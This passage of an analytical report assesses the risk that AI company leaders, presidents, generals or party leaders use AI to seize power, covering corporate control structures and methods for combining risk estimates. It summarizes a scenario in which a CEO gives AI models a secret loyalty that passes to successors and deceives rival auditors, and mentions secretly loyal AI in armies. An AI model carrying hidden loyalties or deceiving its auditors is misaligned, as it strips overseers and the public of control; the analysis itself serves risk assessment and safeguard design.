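A sceptic could say that openings are obvious only afterwards. In August 2024 an opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, alleged that Yoon's government was preparing for martial law, and the presidential office dismissed the claim. Opposition politicians accuse governments of many things, so it would have been reasonable to doubt him.

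The objection is strong for triggers, because nobody could have reliably predicted the date of 3 December. It is much weaker for laws and institutions. In November 2024, anyone could have read the conditions for martial law and learned that an earlier president had ignored the Assembly. An analyst could have written that the Assembly needed only one vote to end martial law, but that its members had to get into the building to hold it. The analyst could thus have identified the gates as a weak point without predicting that anyone would block them.

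In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the openings that nobody used. Suppose an analyst lists 20 comparable openings a year for ten years, and an attempt follows one of them. The chance that a given opening leads to an attempt is then about 0.5 per cent. Yet anyone who studied only the attempt would think the opening had been an unmistakable warning. The analyst should therefore record each opening, with its date, before knowing whether an attempt will follow, and keep the unused ones on the list.

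## A full assessment of one candidate: leaders of frontier AI companies

Leaders of frontier AI companies have more control over AI than any other candidate, but they have hardly any of the other assets needed for political control. The five companies that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

To decide whom to assess, an analyst should first ask who at each company can overrule everyone else, and whether anyone can dismiss that person. The person who runs the company's AI work doesn't always have that power. Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta, but he works for Mark Zuckerberg, who could replace him. The head of Google DeepMind works for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

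### Who can dismiss the leader

Elon Musk has the strongest legal position. SpaceX merged with xAI on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) gives each Class A share one vote and each Class B share ten, and lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board. SpaceX estimated in its *S-1/A#2* that Musk would have about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the listing. By October, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), SpaceX had about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares, so Class B made up 39 per cent of the shares but carried 87 per cent of the votes.

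Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, Fortune (2026) reports, so nobody can dismiss him unless he votes against himself. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told the reporters Wang and Binnie that such a clause is "not common". Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who objects has to replace the board, which gives directors at least a short time to act. SpaceX's board doesn't have this power even briefly.

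Zuckerberg's position at Meta is closer to the usual one. He owns about 13 per cent of the company but controls about 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held just over half of the votes between them for years. They could replace the board if they agreed, but neither could alone. The head of Google DeepMind has no such power.

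Sam Altman, OpenAI's leader, answers to a board chosen by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares. Altman sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business but had no controlling block of votes. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, however, which limited the foundation's independence from the business.

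Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November.

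The founders could give away 98 per cent of their own stock and keep that majority (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Dario Amodei can't use it alone, though, because any four of the seven founders decide how to vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). His sister Daniela, the company's president, is also a founder, so if the two agree they need two of the other five. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

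Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form allowed directors to consider the public interest but didn't make them accountable to the public. The trust was meant to fix that. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and three eventually. The trust also gets advance notice of some major decisions.

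The trust is a limited check on a power grab. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They may therefore learn of a problem only from the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well placed to notice a reckless business plan but would need technical help to find a secret loyalty.

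| Company | Who chooses most directors | Could anyone dismiss the leader against his will? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | No, while he controls the Class B vote |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board could, but he could then replace the board |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they agree | Yes, both the head of DeepMind and Alphabet's chief executive |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, by a board vote |
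| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, by a board vote |

These arrangements are only weak evidence of motive. In 2024 Musk said he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX he has enough votes that nobody can overturn him. That is good evidence that he wants to control his projects, but not that he wants to rule a country.

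### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

A board vote may not be enough to remove a leader. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him but gave few details about why they did. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors brought him back and resigned. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed their letter. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

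A law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the summary the company published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

The directors had the votes to remove Altman, but OpenAI relied on Microsoft's chips and its employees' skills. This is strong evidence that a board can lose to a popular chief executive even when it has the legal power to fire him. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a power grab, because nobody had accused Altman of attempting one. Employees might have sided with the board if the directors had shown them proof of a secret loyalty. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

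For Anthropic and OpenAI, an analyst should therefore separately estimate the chance that the directors would vote to dismiss a dangerous leader and the chance that the dismissal would hold if they did. If each is 50 per cent, the check works only a quarter of the time, although the company's documents describe it as complete.

### Staff who can walk out

Staff could use their leverage against a leader, although OpenAI's staff used theirs to protect one in 2023. Researchers are hard to replace, rival companies want to hire them, and they can start their own companies, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. A leader who announced an illegal plan today would probably lose the people needed to carry it out.

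Automation weakens the leverage employees have when they threaten to quit. If everyone who signed the 2023 letter had left OpenAI, fewer than 70 employees would have remained. If the company needed at least 300 to keep training and running its models, the threat would have been decisive. But if AI cut that number to 50, a leader could let 700 people leave and carry on with the rest. The walkout might even help the leader by removing the people most likely to object.

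The companies are trying to automate this work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A leader could therefore weaken the staff's leverage for ordinary commercial reasons.

Fewer staff also means fewer potential whistleblowers. If 60 people would notice a plot and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With ten people it would be 40 per cent. AI monitors could make up the difference, but only if they reported to someone outside the leader's control and the leader could not switch them off.

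### The October 2026 dismissals and METR's access

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

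The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an independent evaluator of frontier AI, was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

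Both accounts may be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing a legitimate job. The dismissals are weak evidence about Altman's motives, since a company with nothing to hide might also fire people for mishandling secrets. They matter more for opportunity. Whichever account is right, some researchers will tell outside evaluators less if they no longer know what they are allowed to share.

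METR had unusual access at Anthropic and used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

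It is encouraging that an evaluator could publicly contradict the company that had given it access. The reason for the redactions is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. METR also needs each company's consent for such access. And nobody can learn from a measurement of research speed whether the chief executive has a private copy of the best model, without restrictions or logs. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, who might be able to find out.

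### A scenario in which a chief executive takes power

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed public account of how a company leader might succeed. It is fiction built on explicit assumptions. In July 2027, the head of an invented company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will soon take control of his work, and he sincerely wants a good future for humanity. He has sole access to the company's best AI, in a version that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he uses it to plant a secret loyalty in the next model.

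The company's leader makes its AI loyal to him before deciding how to use that loyalty. Each model passes the loyalty to its successor, and by the time the president creates a committee to oversee the company, the committee's own AI is already loyal to the company's leader. The government then merges the rival American projects into his. His AI advises officials, executives and voters, helping his allies slightly more than everyone else. He becomes an adviser to a friendly president and, without a military coup, ends up making the real decisions while the president keeps the title.

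The members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 per cent, if AI systems don't take over themselves. With a 30 per cent chance of an AI takeover, the overall figure would be 1.4 to 14 per cent. Divided equally among five leaders, that is about 0.3 to 2.8 per cent each. These are guesses by people who work on the problem, and the project says the figure would be higher if it included small groups.

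### What depends on each assumption

The scenario assumes that AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend. Its conclusion that the chief executive rules, rather than his AI, depends entirely on this assumption. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, an AI that serves the leader would look the same from outside as one using him until it can discard him. He can't inspect its goals any better than his auditors can. A reader of the scenario added that a model that has learned to pass a hidden loyalty to its successor has also learned to pass on its own goals. This risk should frighten a careful leader but might not stop an overconfident one.

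The plot also stays secret only because nobody can reliably check an AI's goals. The project admits that this is somewhat at odds with the assumption that developers can give AI the goals they want. Both can be true if training works better than testing, or if good tests exist but the company doesn't run them. The project thinks a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely if developers could make AI safe only by slowing down under government supervision, because the leader would lose the privacy he needs.

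A third assumption is that one company is well ahead. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to six months. The rivals suspect its chief executive and get permission to audit his AI with their own, but his AI is capable enough to deceive them. If their systems were equally good, the audit might expose the AI's loyalty to him. He might still control his own company, but he would find it much harder to go on to absorb his rivals and steer the government.

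The project assumes that the leader is power-hungry and leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is. The scenario is therefore not evidence of how likely a real chief executive is to try to concentrate power, and it gives an analyst no reason to raise the motive score.

The case for better internal controls requires only that a leader could have private access to a powerful model and that somebody in that position might someday misuse it. The project recommends monitoring that no employee can tamper with, rules of behaviour that also apply to AI used inside the company, and security that no single person or AI fully understands. It thinks these would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals. It also warns that, instead of giving an AI a secret loyalty, a leader could write a vague preference for himself into the published rules if the people who noticed were too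 loyal or too weak to object.

### The case against, and the replies

A sceptic could point out that company leaders lack soldiers and public legitimacy. They also need the state's permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid, and the state decides who may buy or export advanced chips. Even Musk, whom no shareholder can remove, depends on the US government, which accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

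In the scenario, though, a company leader can get what he lacks from the government. OpenBrain's chief executive governs through the president and so uses the president's legitimacy, and the government gives him his rivals' chips. A government can also depend on a company. If it needs the company's rockets or military AI, it harms itself by punishing the company.

But a president can dismiss an adviser. The AI Futures Project compares the chief executive in its scenario with Musk at the start of Donald Trump's second term, and the comparison supports the sceptics. Musk left the government after about four months and was quarrelling publicly with Trump within days of leaving. Great wealth and ownership of a social network did not make him the real ruler. A supporter of the scenario could reply that Musk had no superhuman AI advising both him and Trump. That is true, but the whole reply then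 depends on how good that AI is.

Rivals are currently close behind one another. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had a weak third quarter in 2026, when its models did less well against those of OpenAI and other companies. A lead that lasts only months is a poor basis for taking over a country. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, and a company that had automated its research might pull ahead internally before anyone else knew.

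A reader commenting on the scenario made the most precise objection, doubting that slight media bias and quiet sabotage of opponents could change political outcomes enough. The reader guessed that these methods would multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by at most ten. How much that increase matters depends on the original odds.

| Chance without AI manipulation | Chance after multiplying the odds by ten |
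|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |

The reader thought the starting chance was too small for a tenfold increase to make success likely, and that a starting chance of 10 per cent would be alarming even without any secret loyalty. The reader also doubted that TikTok, which a few years ago had a comparable ability to influence what people saw, could have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power. A larger effect would probably require manipulation so blatant that the losers would notice.

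The scenario's author replied that the AI would coordinate its influence over everyone at once, with detailed knowledge of what each person wanted, and that the chief executive would start with prestige and take credit for the AI's benefits. The reader then accepted that AI with wildly superhuman political skill probably could do it, but still disagreed about weaker systems. Another reader pointed out that research on influencing large groups doesn't show that AI can get a particular person to take a particular action.

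The objection is strong against the later part of the scenario but weaker against the part inside the company, where the AI might have to persuade only a few managers, perhaps by skewing the experiments they rely on. An analyst can therefore think that a leader has a fair chance of capturing his company's AI but would probably fail to capture the country.

### A range for each factor

The table gives ranges for a typical leader at one of the five companies over the ten years to the end of 2036. These ranges are judgements, and a reasonable analyst could move any of them by a factor of two or three. A "good opening" means a period in which the leader's company is clearly ahead and nobody inside or outside it could quickly detect and stop an attempt.

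| Factor | Range | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means: chance of success, given an attempt during a good opening | Under 1% with today's systems; 5–50% by 2036 | One company's AI runs most military or government systems; experiments show that AI can move specific officials to act | Armed forces use several independent suppliers; robots remain scarce |
| Motive: chance of an attempt, given a good opening | 2–15% | The leader insists on private, unlogged access, or accepts a large loss to get rid of auditors | The leader gives outsiders a veto he can't revoke |
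| Opportunity: chance of a good opening by 2036 | 3–20% | A lead of more than six months; far fewer technical staff; more disputes over what staff may tell evaluators | Rivals stay close; outsiders can inspect access logs that the leader can't alter |

The range for means is the widest because nobody knows how much physical force AI will control by 2036, or how persuasive it will be. Today's figure is low because these leaders have no army and the government has shown it can shut off a company's models.

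The range for motive covers both leaders who want to rule and leaders who might act out of fear of a rival or a government. Little public evidence distinguishes the five leaders' motives. Musk's and Zuckerberg's voting shares show that they want to keep control of their companies. Amodei accepted a trust that can change most of the board, but this is only a modest sign of restraint because he and the other founders kept a majority on other votes.

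Opportunity differs more between companies. If xAI's models take the lead, Musk's opportunity should be nearer the top of the range, because no director can dismiss him. It should be nearer the bottom for the head of Google DeepMind, because his bosses have the authority and the technical staff to investigate him. At OpenAI and Anthropic, opportunity depends on whether directors would act against a popular leader and whether the staff would support the directors.

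Each company could inexpensively list everyone who can use its strongest internal model without restrictions or logging, and have an outside evaluator confirm the list. The confirmed list would narrow the last two ranges at all five companies. If the leader's name were on it, the analyst would need to find out who had approved that access and whether that person could have refused.

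## Combining the three judgements into a ranking

To judge whether a company leader is more dangerous than a president or a general, the analyst has to combine the ranges for each candidate's means, motive and opportunity into a single judgement. The method used to combine them can change who comes first.

Suppose three hypothetical candidates are each scored from 0 to 1 on means, motive and opportunity. A has strong means but little desire for power, B is moderate on all three, and C has a strong desire for power but weak means.

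| Candidate | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.090 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.114 | 0.3 |

Adding the three scores gives the order C, A, B. Multiplying them, or using only the lowest of the three, gives B, C, A. B moves from last to first only because the scores are combined differently, not because of any new information about B.

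### What each rule assumes

Adding the scores is a compensatory rule, so strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another. Under a simple sum, an extra 0.1 on means always cancels a missing 0.1 on motive. A candidate with perfect scores for means and opportunity but no wish to rule would score 2.0 and rank above A, B and C, although they would never make an attempt.

Under a multiplicative rule, that candidate scores zero. Multiplying still allows trade-offs, because doubling one score makes up for halving another. If A's motive doubled to 0.4 and A's means halved to 0.45, the product would still be 0.09. Only a score near zero cannot be offset, because the other scores cannot rise above 1. A candidate with a motive of 0.01 can never have a product above 0.01, and would rank below someone who scored 0.22 on all three factors.

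The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who build national indices, also warns that both adding and multiplying scores let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, though with multiplication a country needs a much higher score elsewhere to offset a low one. Neither method is suitable if, for example, no amount of economic growth should excuse environmental damage.

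A minimum rule ranks candidates by their weakest factor alone, so strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. It suits cases where all three factors are strict requirements and the scarcest one sets the limit. But it ignores the other two scores, so someone who scored 0.3 on all three factors would tie with someone who scored 0.3 on means and 1 on motive and opportunity.

Methods that rule out trade-offs can also produce different orders. The OECD describes another such method, which considers only which country is ahead on each indicator, not by how much. In a simple version, A and B are each ahead of C on two of the three factors, and A and B tie. C therefore comes last, although it came second under the minimum rule and first under the sum.

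### One formula for all three rules

The sum, the product and the minimum are all special cases of a formula that economists use to describe how easily a firm can replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as machines. They call it the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES. For scores *x*, *y* and *z* with equal weights, it is:

score = ((*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ + *z*ʳ) / 3)^(1/*r*)

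The number *r* sets how easily a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. When *r* is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum of their three scores. As *r* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, the combined score approaches the lowest of the three. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*), so it is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum.

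| *r* | Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 | C, A, B |
| 0.5 | Between average and geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | C, B, A |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 | B, C, A |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 | B, C, A |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B, C, A |

B's combined score is the same at every value of *r*, because its three individual scores are equal. The other combined scores fall as *r* falls, which is why *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) discusses averages of this type as a way to penalise unevenness. B passes A when *r* drops below about 0.6 and C below about 0.25. The analyst therefore doesn't need an exact value of *r*. Anyone who thinks the factors are no easier to substitute for one another than they are in a product gets the order B, C, A.

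### Two precedents for multiplying

Defence analysts have long used the formula "threat equals capability times intent". Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by J. David Singer, who wrote that threat-perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent. A perceived threat therefore disappears if either factor falls to zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, concluded that countries should hand their weapons to the United Nations rather than dismantle them. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared.

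Singer's formula is a good reason to consider multiplying the three judgements, but weak evidence that multiplying is correct. It describes how threatened a government feels, which may differ from how much danger it is in, and it has no term for opportunity.

The second precedent is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries on life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean of the three, which treated them as perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* notes. UNDP then switched to a geometric mean to limit how far a high achievement on one dimension could substitute for a low one on another, according to its *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010). A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 used to tie with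 one scoring 0.7 on all three, but with a geometric mean it scores about 0.62 and ranks lower. *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index* (Zambrano, 2011) describes the main innovation as a penalty for low or uneven achievements.

Easterly and Freschi complained that the change to the Human Development Index (HDI) made Africa look much worse than it should. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, which defended the new index, replied that people should judge a method by its principles and not by whether they like its conclusions. Someone ranking presidents and chief executives should likewise choose a rule before seeing whom it puts first, though a surprising result is still a reason to check the rule for mistakes.

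The index is an imperfect model for ranking candidates, though, because each of its dimensions has some value alone. A longer life is worth something even to a poor person. But a candidate with the means to seize power and no motive doesn't pose a third of the risk of one with means, motive and opportunity.

The examples so far weight each factor equally, which the OECD warns can hide the lack of any good reason for the weights. An analyst could instead give less weight to the factor they know least about, which is usually motive. FEMA, the American emergency agency, did something similar for some of its security grants when it cut the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. If motive gets a weight of 0.2, and means and opportunity get 0.4 each, A scores 0.60, B 0.50 and C 0.47. C drops from first to last only because motive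 is hard to measure. Giving motive a wider range would reflect the same uncertainty without treating motive as less important.

### When probabilities can be multiplied

There is a better argument for multiplying than either precedent. If the scores are probabilities of the right kind, their product is the probability that a candidate succeeds in seizing power during an opening:

chance of an opening × chance of an attempt, given the opening × chance of success, given that attempt

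The word "given" is essential because the chance of an attempt can depend on whether there is an opening. Suppose an analyst puts a candidate's chance of attempting to seize power at 10 per cent and the chance of an opening at 20 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2 per cent. But if an opening would tempt the candidate, raising the chance of an attempt to 30 per cent, the chance of both is 6 per cent. The original 10 per cent could still be right as an average, if the chance of an attempt without an opening is 5 per cent.

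Success usually depends on the opening too. Suppose an attempt by this candidate has a 50 per cent chance of success during an opening, but only a 20 per cent chance averaged over all conditions. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.4 per cent, while multiplying the conditional figures gives 3 per cent, more than seven times as much.

Errors like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second candidate has the same 20 per cent chance of an opening and a 12 per cent chance of trying whatever the circumstances. Multiplying averages puts the second candidate ahead, by 2.4 per cent to 2 per cent. But the first candidate's true chance of getting an opening and trying during it is 6 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the second. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that correlations left out when factors are multiplied can reverse rankings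 in this way.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined the department's practice of calculating risk as threat times vulnerability times consequences. The reviewers thought this worked for natural hazards, and judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. They found it inadequate for terrorism, because the three factors usually depend on one another. They accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities and multiply those, but thought no simple product could represent feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

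Weakening a safeguard can increase motive as well as opportunity. A general may become more interested in a coup because a legislature has weakened its own guard, whereas lowering a levee doesn't make a river rise. One policy can also move two factors in opposite directions. A generous military budget may reduce soldiers' motive by making them more content, but increase their means by arming them better. After any such change, the analyst has to estimate all three probabilities again.

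### Cox's objections to multiplying scores

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula that American agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Besides ignoring correlations, he argued, it relies on subjective and ambiguous numbers, produces risks that don't add up properly, and can't show how best to divide a budget.

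Some of his criticism is about ordinal scales, on which numbers show only an order. If an analyst rates motive from 1 to 3, a 2 means more motive than a 1, but not necessarily twice as much. Suppose one candidate scores 3, 1 and 2, and another scores 2 on everything. Multiplying the scores gives 6 and 8, so the second candidate ranks higher. But the labels are arbitrary, and if the analyst had labelled the top level 5 instead of 3, the products would be 10 and 8, and the first candidate would rank higher.

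*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. Because the second machine's spills are bigger, it would be rated a high risk and the first only a medium one. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

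*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical tables of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. The tables can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The imaginary president and project head at the start of the comparison of candidates were such a pair, because the one more likely to try would have done much less harm.

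An analyst can avoid the problem of ordinal scales by estimating probabilities instead. Multiplying probabilities makes sense because 40 per cent is twice 20 per cent, though the estimates may be no more accurate than ordinal scores.

Ranking is harder when adversaries adapt. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The attacker therefore chooses the third. A less confident attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they thought most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true. Similarly, a plotter who knew that auditors tested AI models for loyalty to ten named people could act through an eleventh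 person.

Brown and Cox also show that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience. To see how this affects a ranking, suppose that each year a candidate's chance of success is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and that the candidate knows the figure and can try only once. These chances are far too high for any real candidate, but they make the effect easy to see. An impatient candidate tries in the first year the chance is at least 50 per cent, while a patient one waits for 90 per cent.

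| | Impatient candidate | Patient candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a given year | 60% | 20% |
| Average chance of success, given an attempt | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of a successful seizure within one year | 42% | 18% |
| Chance of a successful seizure within ten years | 70% | 80% |

If two candidates have the same means and opportunities, the impatient one is more dangerous this year and the patient one is more dangerous over the decade, so a ranking has to state the period it covers. AI could make more plotters patient. Forethought expects that a head of state with exclusive access to AI advisers could ask them whether the army's systems were loyal enough to support a coup. Fewer people would then make hopeless attempts, so past success rates would underestimate the chance that a new attempt succeeds.

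Not everyone accepts that these objections are fatal. Ezell and others had defended expected losses as "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, and Brown and Cox were answering them. Ezell complained that toy examples don't prove anything about full-sized analyses. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

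Cox would replace the formula with models in which a defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence. This requires some idea of the attacker's goal. An analyst can at least guess the goal of terrorists who want to destroy something, but the goal is the main unknown for a chief executive who may not want power at all. Conditional probabilities are a reasonable compromise, provided the analyst also considers how each candidate would respond if they lost a particular opportunity.

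### Can AI make one factor replace another?

The choice of rule depends partly on what AI will be able to do. If a candidate's AI could supply whatever else the candidate lacked, a compensatory rule would be more accurate.

There is a good case that AI could do a lot to create opportunities as well as replace supporters. Forethought suggests that a head of state could use AI advice to get personally loyal AI systems into the army, and that secretly loyal systems could give a plotter's opponents bad advice. In both cases, strong means would create an opportunity.

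Strong means might even make up for a weak motive. Imagine a leader who values shared power at 1, their own rule at 1.05 and a failed attempt at 0. This leader only slightly prefers ruling alone to sharing power, and would try to seize power only if the chance of success were above 95 per cent. Very few plotters have probably been that confident, but someone whose AI controlled most of an army might be.

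The opposing argument is that motive and opportunity remain strict requirements. If the same leader valued their own rule at 0.8 and feared no rival, they wouldn't try even if success were certain, and more chips wouldn't change that. Opportunity also depends on other people. By Forethought's own account, loyal AI in an army or a ministry is dangerous only after somebody has deployed it there. Forethought also thinks that a leader can't remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces. While one such independent check holds, extra means may help very little, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

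Multiplying the conditional probabilities works whether or not AI can make up for a missing factor, because the estimates can include AI's effects. Suppose a leader has a 5 per cent chance of an opening, a 10 per cent chance of trying if there is one and a 50 per cent chance of success if they try. The product is 0.25 per cent. If better AI lets the leader create openings, and the chance of an opening rises to 20 per cent, the product rises to 1 per cent. If the leader has no wish to rule, the chance of trying is zero, so the product is zero however many openings AI creates. Adding the estimates would let a high score on one factor make up for a missing one, whether or not AI could do so in practice.

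Because the three estimates are multiplied, wrongly entering a zero for any of them removes a candidate from the list. Zero is almost never the right estimate for motive. Suppose an analyst sees no sign of ambition in a candidate but allows a 5 per cent chance of having misjudged them, in which case they would be 40 per cent likely to try. The estimate for motive is then 2 per cent.

### Ranking the five kinds of candidate

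The next table applies this to one candidate of each kind over the ten years to the end of 2036. The executive and the commander are American and the party leader is Chinese, because the two countries have most of the AI computing power. The three factors are the same probabilities as in the assessment of company leaders. For the party leader, success means using AI to get rid of the last people who could overrule him.

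| Candidate | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Basis for the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leader | 5–50% | 2–15% | 3–20% | The full assessment of these leaders |
| National executive | 20–60% | 5–25% | 20–60% | The historical rate of self-coups, lowered for an old democracy; weaker American checks since 2025 |
| Military commander | 30–70% | 1–5% | 2–20% | About half of past coup attempts succeeded, but rich democracies supply very few cases |
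| Ruling party leader | 40–80% | 10–40% | 20–60% | Command of party and army; few formal checks; hardly any evidence on motive |
| Small coalition | 40–80% | 1–4% | 5–35% | Pooled assets, but every member has to agree |

Some of these judgements are better supported than others. The middle of the executive's ranges implies a 6 per cent chance of an attempt in ten years, a moderate discount from the 12 per cent or so that the historical rate of self-coups would give for an average country. The coalition's motive is rated low because several people must agree. If three people each had an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing, all three would agree about 3 per cent of the time. The estimate of the party leader's motive is little more than a guess.

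Taking the middle of each range, the rules give these results.

| Candidate | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party leader | 1.25 (1st) | 6.0% (1st) | 0.25 (1st) |
| National executive | 0.95 (2nd) | 2.4% (2nd) | 0.15 (2nd) |
| Small coalition | 0.83 (3rd) | 0.30% (3rd) | 0.025 (5th) |
| AI company leader | 0.48 (5th) | 0.27% (4th) | 0.085 (3rd) |
| Military commander | 0.64 (4th) | 0.17% (5th) | 0.03 (4th) |

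Only the product is a probability. A sum of 0.95 isn't the chance of anything.

The party leader and the executive take the first two places under every rule. The party leader scores at least as high as the executive on each factor, and the executive scores higher than the company leader on each. Any rule that ranks higher scores above lower ones will therefore put the three in that order, so an analyst who disagrees with that order has to dispute the estimates.

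The other positions depend on the rule. The company leader is last by the sum, because armed force raises the commander's and the coalition's totals. He is third by the lowest score, because the commander's and the coalition's motives are both weaker than his weakest factor. The coalition's weak motive also moves it from third by the sum to last by the lowest score. By the product, the coalition is only just ahead of the company leader, and would fall behind him if its motive were 2.2 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent.

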